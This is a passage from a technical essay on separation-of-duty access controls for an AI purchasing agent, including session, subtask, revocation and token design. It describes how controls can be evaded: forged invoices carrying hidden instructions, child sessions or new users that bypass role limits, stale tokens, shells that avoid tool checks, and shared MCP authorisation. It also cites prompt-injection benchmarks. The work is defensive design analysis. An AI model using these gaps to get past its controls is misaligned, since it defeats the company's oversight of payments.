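| Static historical | ever holding one role after having held the other | yes |
| Dynamic historical | ever activating one role after having activated the other | yes |

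Crampton also worked out which constraints imply others. The static historical constraint implies the other three. The static constraint and the dynamic historical constraint each imply the dynamic constraint, but neither implies the other. For example, if an administrator swaps the agent's role on Tuesday, the agent can satisfy the static constraint and still break the dynamic historical one. An agent that holds both roles but has only ever activated Approver satisfies the dynamic historical constraint and breaks the static one.

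A historical constraint on roles would be too strict for the payables agent, because once it had approved one order, it could never pay any order again. Crampton's typical example instead restricts permissions on one object, so that no user may both raise and issue the same cheque. The purchasing equivalent lets the agent approve one order and pay another, but not approve and pay the same order.

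A company could approximate this by counting every role that has been active since the session opened:

$$\forall (rs,n) \in DSD,\ \forall s \in SESSIONS:\ \Big|\Big(\bigcup_{\tau} \mathit{session\_roles}_{\tau}(s)\Big) \cap rs\Big| < n$$

Here $\mathit{session\_roles}_{\tau}(s)$ is the set of roles active at time $\tau$, and the union covers every moment since the session opened. Dropping a role no longer lowers the count. The standard has no such rule, but a company that adds one will find that the choice of boundary matters a great deal:

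| Boundary | Wednesday's payment | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | refused if the conversation continues | the agent can't pay for any other order in that conversation either |
| Running process | refused unless the program restarts first | a crash resets the count |
| Credential | allowed once Monday's token expires | the rule lasts only as long as the token |
| Business task | refused | the agent can still pay for orders it didn't approve |

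Only a session that lasts for the whole business task gives the intended result. The system would also have to stop the agent from opening a second session for the same order, because the count would start again from zero. Sessions would last for weeks, which would make it slower to withdraw roles and harder to add rules. Storing the approver's identity with the order avoids this trade-off, because the record remains after the session ends.

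### What the agent keeps after dropping a role

After the agent drops Approver, everything it read or wrote in that role may still be in its context, the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. This can include suppliers' emails, the agent's reasons for approving an order and a plan to pay on Wednesday.

A clerk who changes roles remembers what she read in the old one, so DSD never stopped information from carrying over between roles. Unlike the clerk, a language model can mistake text it has read for an instruction. Suppose a forged invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to pay a particular account. When the agent reads the invoice as Approver on Monday, the line has no effect because that role can't release payments. If the line is still in the agent's context when it activates Payer on Wednesday, the agent may follow it.

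However, a developer can clear an agent's memory, which an employer cannot do with a clerk. The program can start the Payer session with an empty context and supply only the order, the delivery record and the invoice. It must also leave out saved notes and summaries of earlier work, since these can carry the same instruction. Storing data under the user's ID and the MCP handle protects it from other users, but the agent is the same user in both roles. A handle it received as Approver will still match its identity as Payer, so the server must check the agent's permissions separately.

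A fresh context removes the plan the agent made on Monday, but the same model still does both checks, and it reads any hidden text in the invoice again when the invoice is reloaded.

Clearing the context is more useful when the conflict is about confidential information. Crampton describes a constraint that forbids a user who has accessed one of two objects from ever accessing the other. It can implement the Chinese Wall model, a policy that keeps someone who has seen one company's documents from seeing a competitor's. A DSD rule can't do this, because an agent could read one supplier's confidential bid, drop that role, activate the role for negotiating with a rival and use what it had learned. If the developer has erased everything from the first negotiation, the agent can safely take part in the second, whereas a human negotiator could not.

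### Withdrawing a role from a running agent

After DeassignUser removes a role from a user, a product may deactivate the role in the user's open session, terminate the session, or wait for it to end. If the product waits, CheckAccess still allows the role's permissions, because it checks only which roles are active in the session, not whether the user still holds them. For the payables agent, the wait might be an hour if a session ends when its token expires, or weeks if a session lasts as long as a business task.

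Waiting also violates the ANSI model's condition that a session's active roles must be among those its user may activate. The formula for DeassignUser includes deleting the session, in square brackets that presumably mark this step as optional.

A product that waits can even let an agent get around an SSD rule:

1. The company has the SSD rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2). The agent holds Payer and has it active in a long session.
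2. An administrator removes Payer from the agent. The product waits for the session to end, so Payer stays active.
3. The administrator assigns Approver to the agent. The SSD check passes because the agent no longer holds Payer.
4. The agent activates Approver in the same session and can now approve and pay.

Crampton's argument that a static constraint implies the dynamic one assumes that a user's role is active only while the user holds it. That assumption fails if the product waits, because the role stays active after the user has lost it. A DSD rule on the same two roles would stop step 4 as long as the agent stayed in one session, but choosing a product that doesn't wait is simpler.

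Deleting the agent's user account may not stop the agent either. The standard lets a product implement DeleteUser by terminating the user's sessions or by waiting for them to end. If the product waits, the administrator may be unable to close the sessions afterwards, because DeleteSession works only if the user still exists. In an emergency, the administrator should suspend the agent's program so that it can't open new sessions, delete its existing sessions, and only then delete the user.

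RevokePermission can act faster, because CheckAccess reads each role's permissions on every call. If an administrator removes "release payments" from the Payer role, the next attempt fails in every session, including those of human payers. Blocking human payers too may be acceptable for a few minutes while someone finds the agent's sessions.

For an agent that runs for weeks, deactivating the role is usually the best of the three options because the agent can continue with other work. Its program must treat the loss of the role as final and not keep retrying payments. Terminating the session is safer if the agent may be compromised, since it could misuse its remaining roles. The program should save its progress regularly so that ending a session doesn't lose weeks of work.

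### Adding a rule while agents are running

Adding a DSD rule becomes much harder with many agents, because any open session that breaks the proposed rule blocks its creation. Suppose 50 agents each have both roles active 5% of the time, independently. The chance that none of them has both active at a given moment, so that CreateDsdSet can succeed, is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If one agent keeps both roles active for its entire three-week session, every attempt fails until that session ends.

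In a product that deactivates withdrawn roles immediately, the administrator can get around this:

1. Find the agents that hold both roles and use DeassignUser to remove Payer from each of them. This also removes Payer from their open sessions.
2. Create the DSD rule. It succeeds if no other session has both roles active.
3. Use AssignUser to give Payer back to the agents.

The agents can't pay anything between steps 1 and 3, but they keep their sessions and the rest of their work. Asking each agent to drop a role is less reliable, because an agent might activate the role again before the administrator creates the rule.

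In a product that waits, step 1 leaves Payer active and the rule still fails.

The new DSD rule also does not cover anything that happened before it was created. If the agent approved an order on Monday and then dropped Approver, the administrator can create the rule on Tuesday, and the agent can still pay for that order on Wednesday.

### Limiting how long permissions last

#### Roles that expire when unused

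To stop users from keeping roles that they no longer need, Mühlbacher and Praher (2009), in *DS RBAC*, extended the standard so that unused roles expire. Each role has a time to live, and the session records when the user activated or last used it. A role $r$ remains usable while

$$\mathit{last\_used}(r) + \mathit{ttl}(r) \ge \mathit{current\_time}$$

If the Payer role has a time to live of 30 minutes and the agent last used it at 10:00, a payment at 10:31 causes what Mühlbacher and Praher call a role fault. A program called the role fault handler then decides whether to reactivate the role. It might ask for a password or a fingerprint, or just log the fault. A password is a poor check on an agent, since its program can supply one automatically. Asking a person, or checking that a payment is due, would be more useful.

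The timer measures inactivity, so a busy agent can keep a role active indefinitely. If the agent checks the payment queue every five minutes and only Payer lets it do so, Payer never expires. In Mühlbacher and Praher's design, the system ranks all roles by how much damage their misuse could cause. When several roles in a session carry the same permission, using it renews only the lowest-ranked one. If the session also has a lower-ranked role that can read the queue, the checks renew that role and Payer can expire.

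This ranking creates its own gap. Suppose a session contains an expired Receiver role and an active Payer role. Both roles can read orders, and Receiver ranks lower. When the agent reads an order, the system renews Receiver without calling the role fault handler, so the agent can confirm deliveries again without any check on whether it should.

Expired roles still count towards DSD limits, so an agent whose Approver role has expired must drop it before activating Payer. This prevents a conflict if the expired role is reactivated. But the agent can still drop Approver and activate Payer later. Mühlbacher and Praher give a formal model and pseudo-code but no experiment, so it is unclear how often roles would expire during useful work.

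#### Time limits on role activation

A fixed time limit ends a role's activation even if the agent is using the role constantly. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and giving it extra privileges only for the duration of a workflow. The agent starts with a minimal role, activates a more powerful one for the workflow and returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. This fits the standard's model well, since the agent remains the same user while its active roles change.

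Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. If a payables agent's access expires "when the workflow ends", it could last several weeks, so the company should also set a limit in minutes for the Payer role. The guidance is sensible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much it reduces misuse.

Agents that run on a schedule need authority that lasts longer than one activation. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a "standing delegation" that the owner can revoke and that keeps the agent under regularly refreshed policies. An agent that makes weekly payments could then run without anyone approving each activation and still follow the company's latest rules.

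#### Permissions for each task

A system can also choose permissions for each task before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this on 100 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. It weighted 15 permissions by risk and compared each method with giving the agent all 15 for every task. Fixed limits for each department's role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a classifier, a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task's description, increased the reduction to 84.4%.

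The improvement is large, but 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those mistaken removals. Before the experiments, the author decided that practical use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. None of the tested settings met both conditions. A company could use the classifier's predictions as suggestions and have a person approve any extra permission that a task turns out to need.

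The evaluation also covered rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. With the classifier switched off, removing one permission from each forbidden pair in advance blocked 57 of 600 legitimate tasks, 56 of which didn't need both permissions. The paper therefore proposes blocking one permission in a pair only after the agent has used the other, but it didn't test this.

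In purchasing, such a rule could stop Wednesday's payment if the system treated the whole purchase as one task. If it treated approval and payment as separate tasks, each would use only one of the two permissions, and the agent could both approve the purchase and pay for it.

#### Revoking work already in progress

Suppose an administrator withdraws Payer on Friday, but the agent has already scheduled a payment at the bank for Monday. Ending the session doesn't necessarily cancel that payment. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for establishing when withdrawn authority can no longer cause new effects:

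1. A central record retires the old authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service installs a "fence" at the point where an action takes effect. After that, it refuses actions that depend on the old authority.
3. Each service accounts for work that it accepted before its fence was in place, and for messages in transit to other services.
4. A coordinator combines the reports and declares the revocation complete only if nothing is missing or contradictory.

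If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", even after a timeout. Work that also has valid authority from another source can continue, but only after the system explicitly switches it to that source. For example, withdrawing the agent's authority need not cancel a payment that Ben has separately authorised.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with simulated late actions. An already scheduled action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that retired the authority without installing a fence. It failed in both runs that retired the authority and installed a fence, and in tests with a restarted process and an outdated one. All 17 tests had the expected outcome, but no outside service took part. The results support putting the final check where the payment takes effect, which requires the bank or payment system to cooperate. If it offers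 no way to cancel or query a scheduled payment, the administrator can't know whether Friday's withdrawal came in time.

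## Applying role limits to subtasks and parallel sessions

Suppose the company has the DSD rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) and the payables agent is working on order 307 in a parent session with Approver active. The agent starts a subtask to pay the invoice, and its program opens a child session for the same user with Payer active. The call succeeds because CreateSession, as ANSI defines it, checks only the new session. The agent can then both approve the order and pay for it.

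Larger role sets have the same problem. An agent can activate up to $n-1$ roles from the set in each session, so it needs only $\lceil k/(n-1) \rceil$ sessions to have all $k$ active at once. Under an SSD rule, the same formula gives the smallest number of people who can cover the roles. For the four purchasing roles with $n = 3$, a parent session and one child session are enough. With $n = 2$, the agent needs a parent session and three child sessions, which a framework that runs subtasks in parallel might open anyway.

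### Three ways to run a subtask

A developer can run a subtask inside the parent's session, in a new session of the same user, or as a new user.

| | Inside the parent's session | New session, same user | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an SSD rule counts | the agent's roles | the agent's roles | the new user's roles, apart from the parent's |
| What a DSD rule counts | all roles active in the shared session | roles active in the child session | roles active in the new user's session |
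| Where the DSD check happens | AddActiveRole | CreateSession, then AddActiveRole for later roles | CreateSession, then AddActiveRole for later roles |
| Can the subtask use Payer while the parent has Approver active? | no | yes | yes |
| What the subtask can do | anything the parent's active roles permit | only what its own active roles permit | only what its own active roles permit |

If subtasks run inside the parent's session, DSD works as intended, but the subtasks share every active role. If one subtask activates Payer while another is reading suppliers' emails, a forged email can cause the second subtask to make a payment.

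Running each subtask in a new session for the same user limits it to the roles it needs, but dynamic separation of duty (DSD) checks each session separately, so it doesn't stop the user from activating conflicting roles in different sessions. Static separation of duty (SSD) still applies because it restricts which roles the user can be assigned.

If a subtask runs as a new user, neither check connects it to its parent. The agent's program would also need permission to create users and assign roles, which is a lot of power for a program that a language model directs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that formal separation can turn into self-approval in this arrangement. Counting roles for each owner would detect the conflict if the system recorded the parent's owner as the owner of every new identity.

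Another remedy is to mark the parent and its subtasks as conflicting users. Lecture slides by Ahn (2000) include a constraint of this kind, written in RCL 2000, a language for role constraints that Ahn developed with Ravi Sandhu. For a set of conflicting roles $cr$ and a set of conflicting users $cu$, it requires

$$\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{r \in cr} \mathit{assigned\_users}(r)\Big) \cap cu\Big| \le 1$$

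At most one of the conflicting users may hold any conflicting roles. If the parent holds Approver, no subtask can hold Payer. No subtask can hold Approver either, so the parent can't delegate approvals to its subtasks.

### Counting active roles across sessions

Ahn and Sandhu's user-based rule would catch the child session for order 307, because it limits the active roles in all of a user's open sessions taken together. A task-based rule applies the same limit, at most $n-1$ roles from the set, to all sessions of one task $w$, whichever users they belong to:

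$$\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{s \in \mathit{task\_sessions}(w)} \mathit{session\_roles}(s)\Big) \cap rs\Big| \le n-1$$

Here, a task consists of a parent session and all its descendants. For order 307, the parent session has Approver active and the child session requests Payer. Under either rule, the union of active roles would contain two roles, but the limit is one, so the system refuses to open the child session with Payer active.

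The rules differ in other cases:

| Situation, with the rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) | Standard DSD | User-based | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent has Approver, child of the same user has Payer | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Parent has Approver, child is a new user with Payer | allow | allow | refuse |
| One user has two separate tasks, one with Approver and one with Payer | allow | refuse | allow |
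| Parent drops Approver, then a child activates Payer | allow | allow | allow |

The agent could evade the user-based rule, but not the task-based rule, by creating a new user for the subtask. However, the task-based rule lets the agent approve order 307 in one task while paying for order 298 in another, which the user-based rule prevents. This is a risk even though the orders are different, because the Payer role permits the agent to release payments for any order, so the session for order 298 could also pay for order 307. A company can safely rely on the task-based rule alone only if something else confines each session to its own order.

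Like the user-based rule, the task-based rule is at least as strict as the standard's, as long as every session belongs to a task. A company could apply both, but the user-based rule slows down a busy agent, because while the agent has Approver active for one of its open orders, it can't pay for any of the others.

The task-based rule should not count everyone who works on an order. If Ana approves order 307 in her own session while Ben has Payer active in his, the company has the separation it wants. The agent's count excludes their sessions because the agent didn't open them.

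The standard's CreateSession function doesn't record which session opened another, so the agent's program has to give each task an identifier and copy it to every child session. The identifier must remain valid after the parent session ends. Otherwise, a child session that is still running would no longer be counted, even with the Payer role active.

Both rules can also leave an agent stuck. If the parent keeps Approver active while it waits for the payment subtask, the subtask can't get Payer, and each waits for the other. The parent can avoid this by dropping Approver before it starts the subtask, but every rule in the table then allows the payment, because the roles are never active together. The union rules make an agent switch between the roles instead of holding both at once. To stop it from approving and paying for the same order, the system must also keep a history.

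### Two subtasks that activate roles at the same moment

A union rule can fail even when the formula in the code is correct. Suppose the parent has no purchasing role active and starts two subtasks together:

1. Child A requests Approver. The system looks up the roles active in the task and finds none.
2. Before the system records A's role, child B requests Payer. The system looks up the task's roles and again finds none.
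3. The system calculates that A would bring the count to one, and activates Approver.
4. The system calculates from its earlier reading that B would also bring the count to one, and activates Payer.

The task now has two conflicting roles active, although each request passed the check. To prevent this, the lock has to cover every session the rule counts: all of the user's sessions for the user-based rule, and all of the task's sessions for the task-based rule. Locking only each child's own session wouldn't help, because A and B change different sessions. A database transaction may not be enough either. Under snapshot isolation, a common setting, two transactions can read the same old data and both succeed, as long as they write to different rows.

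Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, analyse the same problem for spending limits. In their example, a user permits one flight booking and the agent delegates the job to two other agents. If each has its own allowance of one booking, they can book two flights. Wei and Xiong propose a shared ledger that checks the limit and reserves the amount in a single atomic step, so no other request can come between the check and the reservation.

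Wei and Xiong prove that if a task has a budget $B$ and every action reserves its cost this way, the total that the agents commit never exceeds $B$, regardless of the number of agents or the timing of their actions. At the start, the reserved and committed amounts add up to no more than $B$. The ledger accepts a reservation only if this remains true, and committing an action only moves its amount from reserved to committed.

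The theorem is about budgets, but the argument also works for roles. A DSD rule gives each task $n-1$ places for roles from the set, and each activation proceeds as follows:

1. The system locks the task's record.
2. It counts the different roles from the set that are active in the task, including the requested one.
3. If the count is below $n$, it records the new role as active. Otherwise, it refuses.
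4. It releases the lock.

If A's request gets the lock first, B's request waits. By the time the system checks B's request, the count includes Approver, so the system refuses to activate Payer. The number of different active roles starts at zero, and no activation can raise it above $n-1$.

Unlike money, one place under a role limit can serve several sessions at once. If two child sessions both have Approver active, it counts once in the union of their active roles. When one child drops the role, the other is still using it, so the system has to track how many sessions have it active and free the place only when the last one drops it.

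Retries can also leave a role active by mistake. Suppose the program requests a child session with Payer, receives no reply and sends the request again. The system may open two sessions when the program has a record of only one. When the program closes that one, the other keeps Payer active, and nobody in the task can activate Approver. Wei and Xiong give each logical operation a key that stays the same when the program retries it. With such a key, the system can recognise the repeated request and return the first session.

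They also specify what to do in uncertain cases. If a program can't reach the ledger, it must refuse the action. If nobody knows whether an action succeeded, its reservation counts as used until somebody finds out. A child session that stops responding should keep its place until the system confirms that the session has ended.

A limit on each task doesn't limit the total, because an agent can split its work into ten tasks, each with a fresh budget of $B$, and spend $10B$. Wei and Xiong therefore give each user or agent a budget that carries over between tasks. For roles, the user-based rule similarly limits an agent that opens a second parent session to get a fresh count. The argument for atomic checks is convincing because it rests on simple arithmetic, but Wei and Xiong measured no deployed system, so the overhead of a shared ledger under heavy parallel use is unknown.

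### Keeping a record between sessions

Chadwick and colleagues designed multi-session separation of duties (MSoD) for business processes that outlast a single session. They reject the standard's SSD assumption that one administrative system controls all of a user's role assignments, which fails when several organisations work together and each assigns roles without knowing which roles the others have assigned. They also reject its DSD assumption that roles conflict only when they are active at the same time, because someone can prepare a cheque in one session and issue it in another. A user may also disclose only some of their roles in each session, as a child session does when it presents only Payer.

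Their solution ties each rule to a "business context" instead of a session. A context can be one purchase order, one audit period or a whole organisation. An exclamation mark in a rule applies it to each instance separately, while an asterisk applies it across all instances together. For the payables agent, the rule could be

$$\mathit{MMER}(\{\text{Approver}, \text{Payer}\},\, 2,\, \text{"Order=!"})$$

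where MMER stands for multi-session mutually exclusive roles. It means that no user may use both roles on the same order, in any number of sessions. With "Order=\*", nobody who had approved any order could pay for any other, which is much closer to an SSD rule.

A second kind of rule lists permissions instead of roles. A rule that separates "approve order" from "release payment" applies whichever role grants them, so the finance department couldn't bypass it by adding the payment permission to a Month-End Clerk role. Listing the same permission twice stops a user from exercising it twice in one context. Chadwick and colleagues use this for tax refunds that need approval from two different managers. A company could use it to require two approvers for large orders.

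Each time the system grants an action to which an MSoD rule applies, it stores six facts: the user's ID, the active roles, the operation, the object, the business context and the time. It doesn't store refusals. Suppose the agent approves order 307 on Monday and a child session tries to pay for it on Wednesday:

1. On Monday, the system grants the approval and records that this user acted as Approver on order 307.
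2. Monday's session ends, but the record remains.
3. On Wednesday, the child session requests the payment with Payer active. The ordinary RBAC check passes.
4. The system finds the MSoD rule for order 307 and searches the user's earlier records in that context. It finds Approver.
5. Approver and Payer together reach the forbidden number, two, so the system refuses the payment.

The system makes this check when the agent tries to act, not when it activates a role. If the parent had the Approver role active but never used it on order 307, the child could pay the order. The system would then refuse any attempt by the same user to approve it.

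MSoD does not remove the concurrency problem. The published procedure reads the old records first and stores the new one at the end, without a lock. If an order needs two approvals and two child sessions of the same agent each submit one at the same moment, both could find an empty history and succeed. Reading the old records, making the decision and storing the new record have to form one atomic step here too.

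The history has several costs:

- **Identity:** the system needs the user's ID for every request, and the ID must stay the same between sessions. Ordinary RBAC can decide from roles alone.
- **Context:** every request must name the business context.
- **Storage:** the system must keep records until the process ends. If a rule doesn't say which step is the last, an administrator may have to delete old records by hand.
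- **Start-up time:** PERMIS, the access control software in which Chadwick and colleagues implemented MSoD, kept the history in memory and rebuilt it from audit logs at each start. They expected this to be too slow at scale and planned to move the history to a database.

The identity requirement matters most for agents. Chadwick and colleagues cite Shibboleth, a login system that can give a person a different identifier in each session, which would hide the connection between the person's actions. A framework that creates a new user for each subtask has the same effect. Recording the identity of the top-level agent or its owner alongside the subtask's identity would restore the connection.

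MSoD fits the purchasing problem best because its rules can apply to a single order across any number of sessions. The evidence for it consists of a design and a working implementation, with no timings or tests of how many wrongful actions it prevents.

### One action history for a chain of agents

A more recent design, described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), keeps the history in a single session that all the subtasks share. It treats a person, the agent they instruct and all of that agent's sub-agents as one chain. Each sub-agent has its own identity and permissions, but a gateway outside the language model keeps one record of the types of action the whole chain has taken. Before allowing a tool call, the gateway checks whether the action would complete a forbidden combination.

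Suppose the company forbids the pair (approve, pay). The parent approves order 307 and starts a sub-agent to pay for it. The gateway finds "approve" in the shared history and refuses the payment, even though the sub-agent is a different user and has never approved anything. Dropping a role doesn't lift the restriction, because the history records actions, not roles. A sub-agent inherits all of its parent's forbidden combinations and may receive more, but it can't remove any.

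The history records types of action but not the orders they concern, so after approving order 307, the chain can't pay for order 307 or order 298 in the same session. The payables agent would therefore need a separate session for each order. Muruaga's system also keeps no history between sessions, so the agent could still approve order 307 in one session and pay for it in another. MSoD avoids both problems by attaching the history to the order.

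Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. For each forbidden outcome, the list must include at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The list must also stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must process requests one at a time. Role activation needs the same protection against simultaneous requests.

Muruaga tested the list of forbidden combinations on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools. With a complete list, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of another 510 attacks succeeded because they needed only a single action within the agent's permissions, which a list of forbidden combinations can't block.

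In 99 tests with chains of two to eight delegations, the system always reached the expected decision. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants, and the system blocked 23. The one that succeeded read data in one session and sent it out in another, which the design permits.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks under attack, the protection lowered the agent's completion rate for user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points without such approval. These figures include the effects of the system's other checks, such as whether an action fits the user's stated goal.

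The checks took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile. Muruaga measured this on an idle computer with one request at a time, so the results don't show how long sub-agents would wait when many need the same history. The benchmarks mostly concern stolen data and unwanted actions. They support the general method of checking combinations across a chain, but they don't test whether it keeps approval and payment separate in a real purchasing system.

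### Limiting a child to its parent's permissions

By contrast, *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name for running agents, in which each subtask is a separately named agent with its own grant, a record of what it may do. To start a child, a parent requests a grant for it, and L3M refuses if the request goes beyond the parent's own grant.

If a parent can approve but not pay, none of its children can pay, so an agent that holds only one of the conflicting roles cannot gain the other through a new user. But a parent that can do both may give one permission to each of two children, which can then together approve and pay for the same order. Checking that each child's permissions fall within the parent's does not prevent this, so separation of duty has to be checked across all the children together.

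L3M builds in some separations. An agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself, and only a person can approve a Makefile, a file of build commands, for agents to run. Any later edit cancels that approval. Eisenach and colleagues say that L3M doesn't force anyone to use other separations, such as having one agent build a program and another run it. To separate approval from payment, a person would have to start two top-level agents with different grants.

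By default, an agent can message its descendants and the agents above it, but not its siblings. A child agent with the approving role therefore can't directly instruct a sibling with the paying role. Their parent can still relay the message, so this restriction limits accidental influence more than deliberate evasion.

L3M's treatment of budgets is also useful for role limits. A parent lends each child part of its own allowance of model calls. After a successful batch of loans, the amounts satisfy

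$$\sum_i \mathit{child\_limit}_i + \mathit{parent\_available} \le \mathit{parent\_limit}$$

A company could lend places for active roles in the same way. Under a rule over the four purchasing roles with $n = 3$, a task has two places because it can't have three of the roles active at once. If the parent lends one place to each of two children, each child can have one role active and the task stays within the limit. The children don't need a shared lock to activate a role, because the parent has already divided the limit between them.

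The saving makes the system less flexible. Two children that both use Payer take up two places, although the task-based rule would count only one role. With $n = 2$, the task has a single place, so only one of its sessions can have any role from the set active at a time. The system would also have to ensure that a child has dropped its role before its place returns to the parent. Eisenach and colleagues proved the budget limit only for a single batch of loans, and they note that later loans and returns need further proof.

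Experiments with L3M used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work, to measure the effects of restricting tools. With three attempts at each task, L3M's success rate was 41.7% when the agent could run shell commands and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Having a second model review shell commands increased model calls by roughly 85%, with no clear change in success. These results give some idea of the drawbacks of tight limits, but none of the experiments gave conflicting duties to different children of the same agent.

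## Testing whether the activation check governs what the agent does

Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) limits which roles a session can have active, but the payables agent approves orders and makes payments through its tools, not by activating roles. The activation check therefore protects the company only if the agent's actions stay within the roles active at the time.

### From an active role to a tool call

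In the standard, CheckAccess connects roles to actions. Suppose the agent's program has activated Payer, and the language model writes a call to release the payment for invoice 4471:

1. The program gives CheckAccess the session, the operation ("release") and the object (the payment for invoice 4471).
2. CheckAccess confirms that all three exist.
3. It looks for an active role in that session that has the permission.
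4. It returns true if it finds one and false if it doesn't.
5. The program carries out the call or refuses it.

Leaving out the confirmation in step 2, the rule in ANSI's text is

$$\mathit{CheckAccess}(s, op, ob) = \text{true} \iff \exists\, r \in \mathit{session\_roles}(s):\ ((op, ob), r) \in PA$$

The formula doesn't include DSD. The DSD component of the standard replaces CreateSession and AddActiveRole with stricter versions but leaves CheckAccess unchanged. This is reasonable in principle, because if no session can ever have too many conflicting roles active, a second check at every action would find nothing. But if a bug lets a session activate both Approver and Payer, CheckAccess allows both approvals and payments, and no function reports the conflict.

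CheckAccess also doesn't verify who is calling it. It takes only a session, an operation and an object, and returns a result for whichever session the caller names. AddActiveRole, DropActiveRole and DeleteSession also take a user, and fail if the session doesn't belong to that user. CheckAccess doesn't enforce its result either. The standard has no function that performs the operation, so step 5 depends entirely on the program that called CheckAccess.

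### When the activation check limits actions

The aim is that, at any time $\tau$, the permissions the agent can use through its session $s$ all come from roles active in that session:

$$\mathit{usable}_{\tau}(s) \subseteq \bigcup_{r \in \mathit{session\_roles}_{\tau}(s)} \mathit{assigned\_permissions}(r)$$

This holds under three conditions:

- **Complete checking:** every action needs either a yes from CheckAccess when it takes effect or a valid credential, and a refusal stops it.
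- **Correct session:** the check names the session in which the agent is working.
- **Matching credentials:** a credential carries only permissions of the session's active roles, and stops working once no active role supplies them.

To see why, suppose an action succeeds. If CheckAccess allowed it, a role active in the agent's own session has the permission. If a service accepted a credential instead, an active role still supplies the permission. In both cases, the activation check has kept the number of active roles from the conflicting set below $n$.

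The argument covers one session at one moment, so it doesn't apply to a child session with other roles. It also covers roles but not the permissions inside them, so an agent acting as an Approver can still pay if someone has also given that role the payment permission.

Agents can easily break each of the conditions.

#### Actions that avoid the check

A check on one tool achieves little if the agent can get the same effect with another. *AuthorityLens* compared the coding agent OpenCode in its Plan configuration and its less restricted Build configuration. Plan restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. Of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, OpenCode could bring about the same 537 in both configurations. Gemini CLI, a similar agent from Google, removes the shell in its Plan mode and could bring about only 76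 of the outcomes there, compared with 552 in its default mode.

These results concern coding agents, but a shell or a general database tool could let the payables agent avoid a check on its "release payment" tool in the same way.

Delays cause a different problem. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an action can take effect after the approval under which the agent prepared it has ended, so checking only the call that started the work isn't enough. The condition therefore requires a check when the action takes effect.

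#### Checks on the wrong session

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a flaw in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. A server may correctly authorise one caller, but it then stores the result for the whole server and reuses it for calls from other agents.

Suppose agent A activates Payer and makes a payment, and the server records that payments are authorised. Agent B, which has only Approver active, then requests a payment. The server finds the stored result and allows the payment. In the standard's terms, it has used the access decision for A's session to authorise a request from B's session.

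The paper's analysis tool follows each path through a server's code from a tool call to a sensitive operation. It reports a problem if the path relies on an authorisation that the server hasn't tied to the caller, even if the server has authorisation checks elsewhere. A company that can read its servers' code could look for the same problem by hand.

#### Credentials that permit too much

An access token stores the result of an earlier check, but it may record that result imprecisely. Wei and Xiong give the example of a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy becomes a credential that allows the agent to send mail. The mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so no step enforces the original restriction.

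Role activation can lose its effect in the same way. If the agent's program obtains one token at start-up with permission to approve and pay, and every service accepts that token, the agent can do both regardless of which roles are active. DSD would still refuse a conflicting activation, but the refusal would not stop the agent from both approving and paying.

### A token that outlasts its role

A token can match the active roles when a service issues it and stop matching a few minutes later. For example, a company might have the DSD rule ({Approver, Payer}, 2) and tokens that last 60 minutes.

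| Minute | What happens | Active role | Can the agent approve? | Can the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program activates Approver and obtains a token for it | Approver | yes | no |
| 5 | The program drops Approver, activates Payer and obtains a token for it | Payer | yes, with the old token | yes |
| 60 | The Approver token expires | Payer | no | yes |

From minute 5 to minute 60, the agent can use both permissions. DSD reports no conflict, because the session never has more than one of the two roles active. In general, if a token lasts $L$ minutes and the agent activates the conflicting role $a$ minutes after the token's issue, both permissions can remain usable for up to

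$$\max(0,\ L - a)$$

minutes. Here that is $60 - 5 = 55$. The overlap can be as long as the token's whole lifetime if the program renews the token just before it drops the role.

The old token lets the agent approve an order in the middle of a payment run without switching roles. DSD would still let the agent approve an order at minute 4 and pay for it at minute 6, but the switch between roles gives the surrounding program a chance to cancel unfinished approvals, clear the model's context and decide whether a payment is due. With the old token, the agent can skip those steps. If it reads a forged invoice while acting as Payer, it could then approve and pay for the order in the same run. ANSI describes DSD's support for least privilege as "timely revocation of trust", and a delay of 55 minutes is too long for software that can complete both actions in seconds.

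There are several ways to shorten or close the gap:

- **Shorter tokens.** With five-minute tokens, the overlap is at most five minutes. This is easy to set up, but still leaves an agent plenty of time.
- **Revocation.** The program revokes the token when it drops the role. This works only if the service looks for revoked tokens. A service that checks just the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the old one.
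- **A fresh check for each action.** The service calls CheckAccess itself before it acts. This closes the gap, apart from actions already in progress, but adds a request to every call and stops the agent's work when the access control system is down.
- **Waiting.** The system counts a role as active until every token for it has expired or stopped working.

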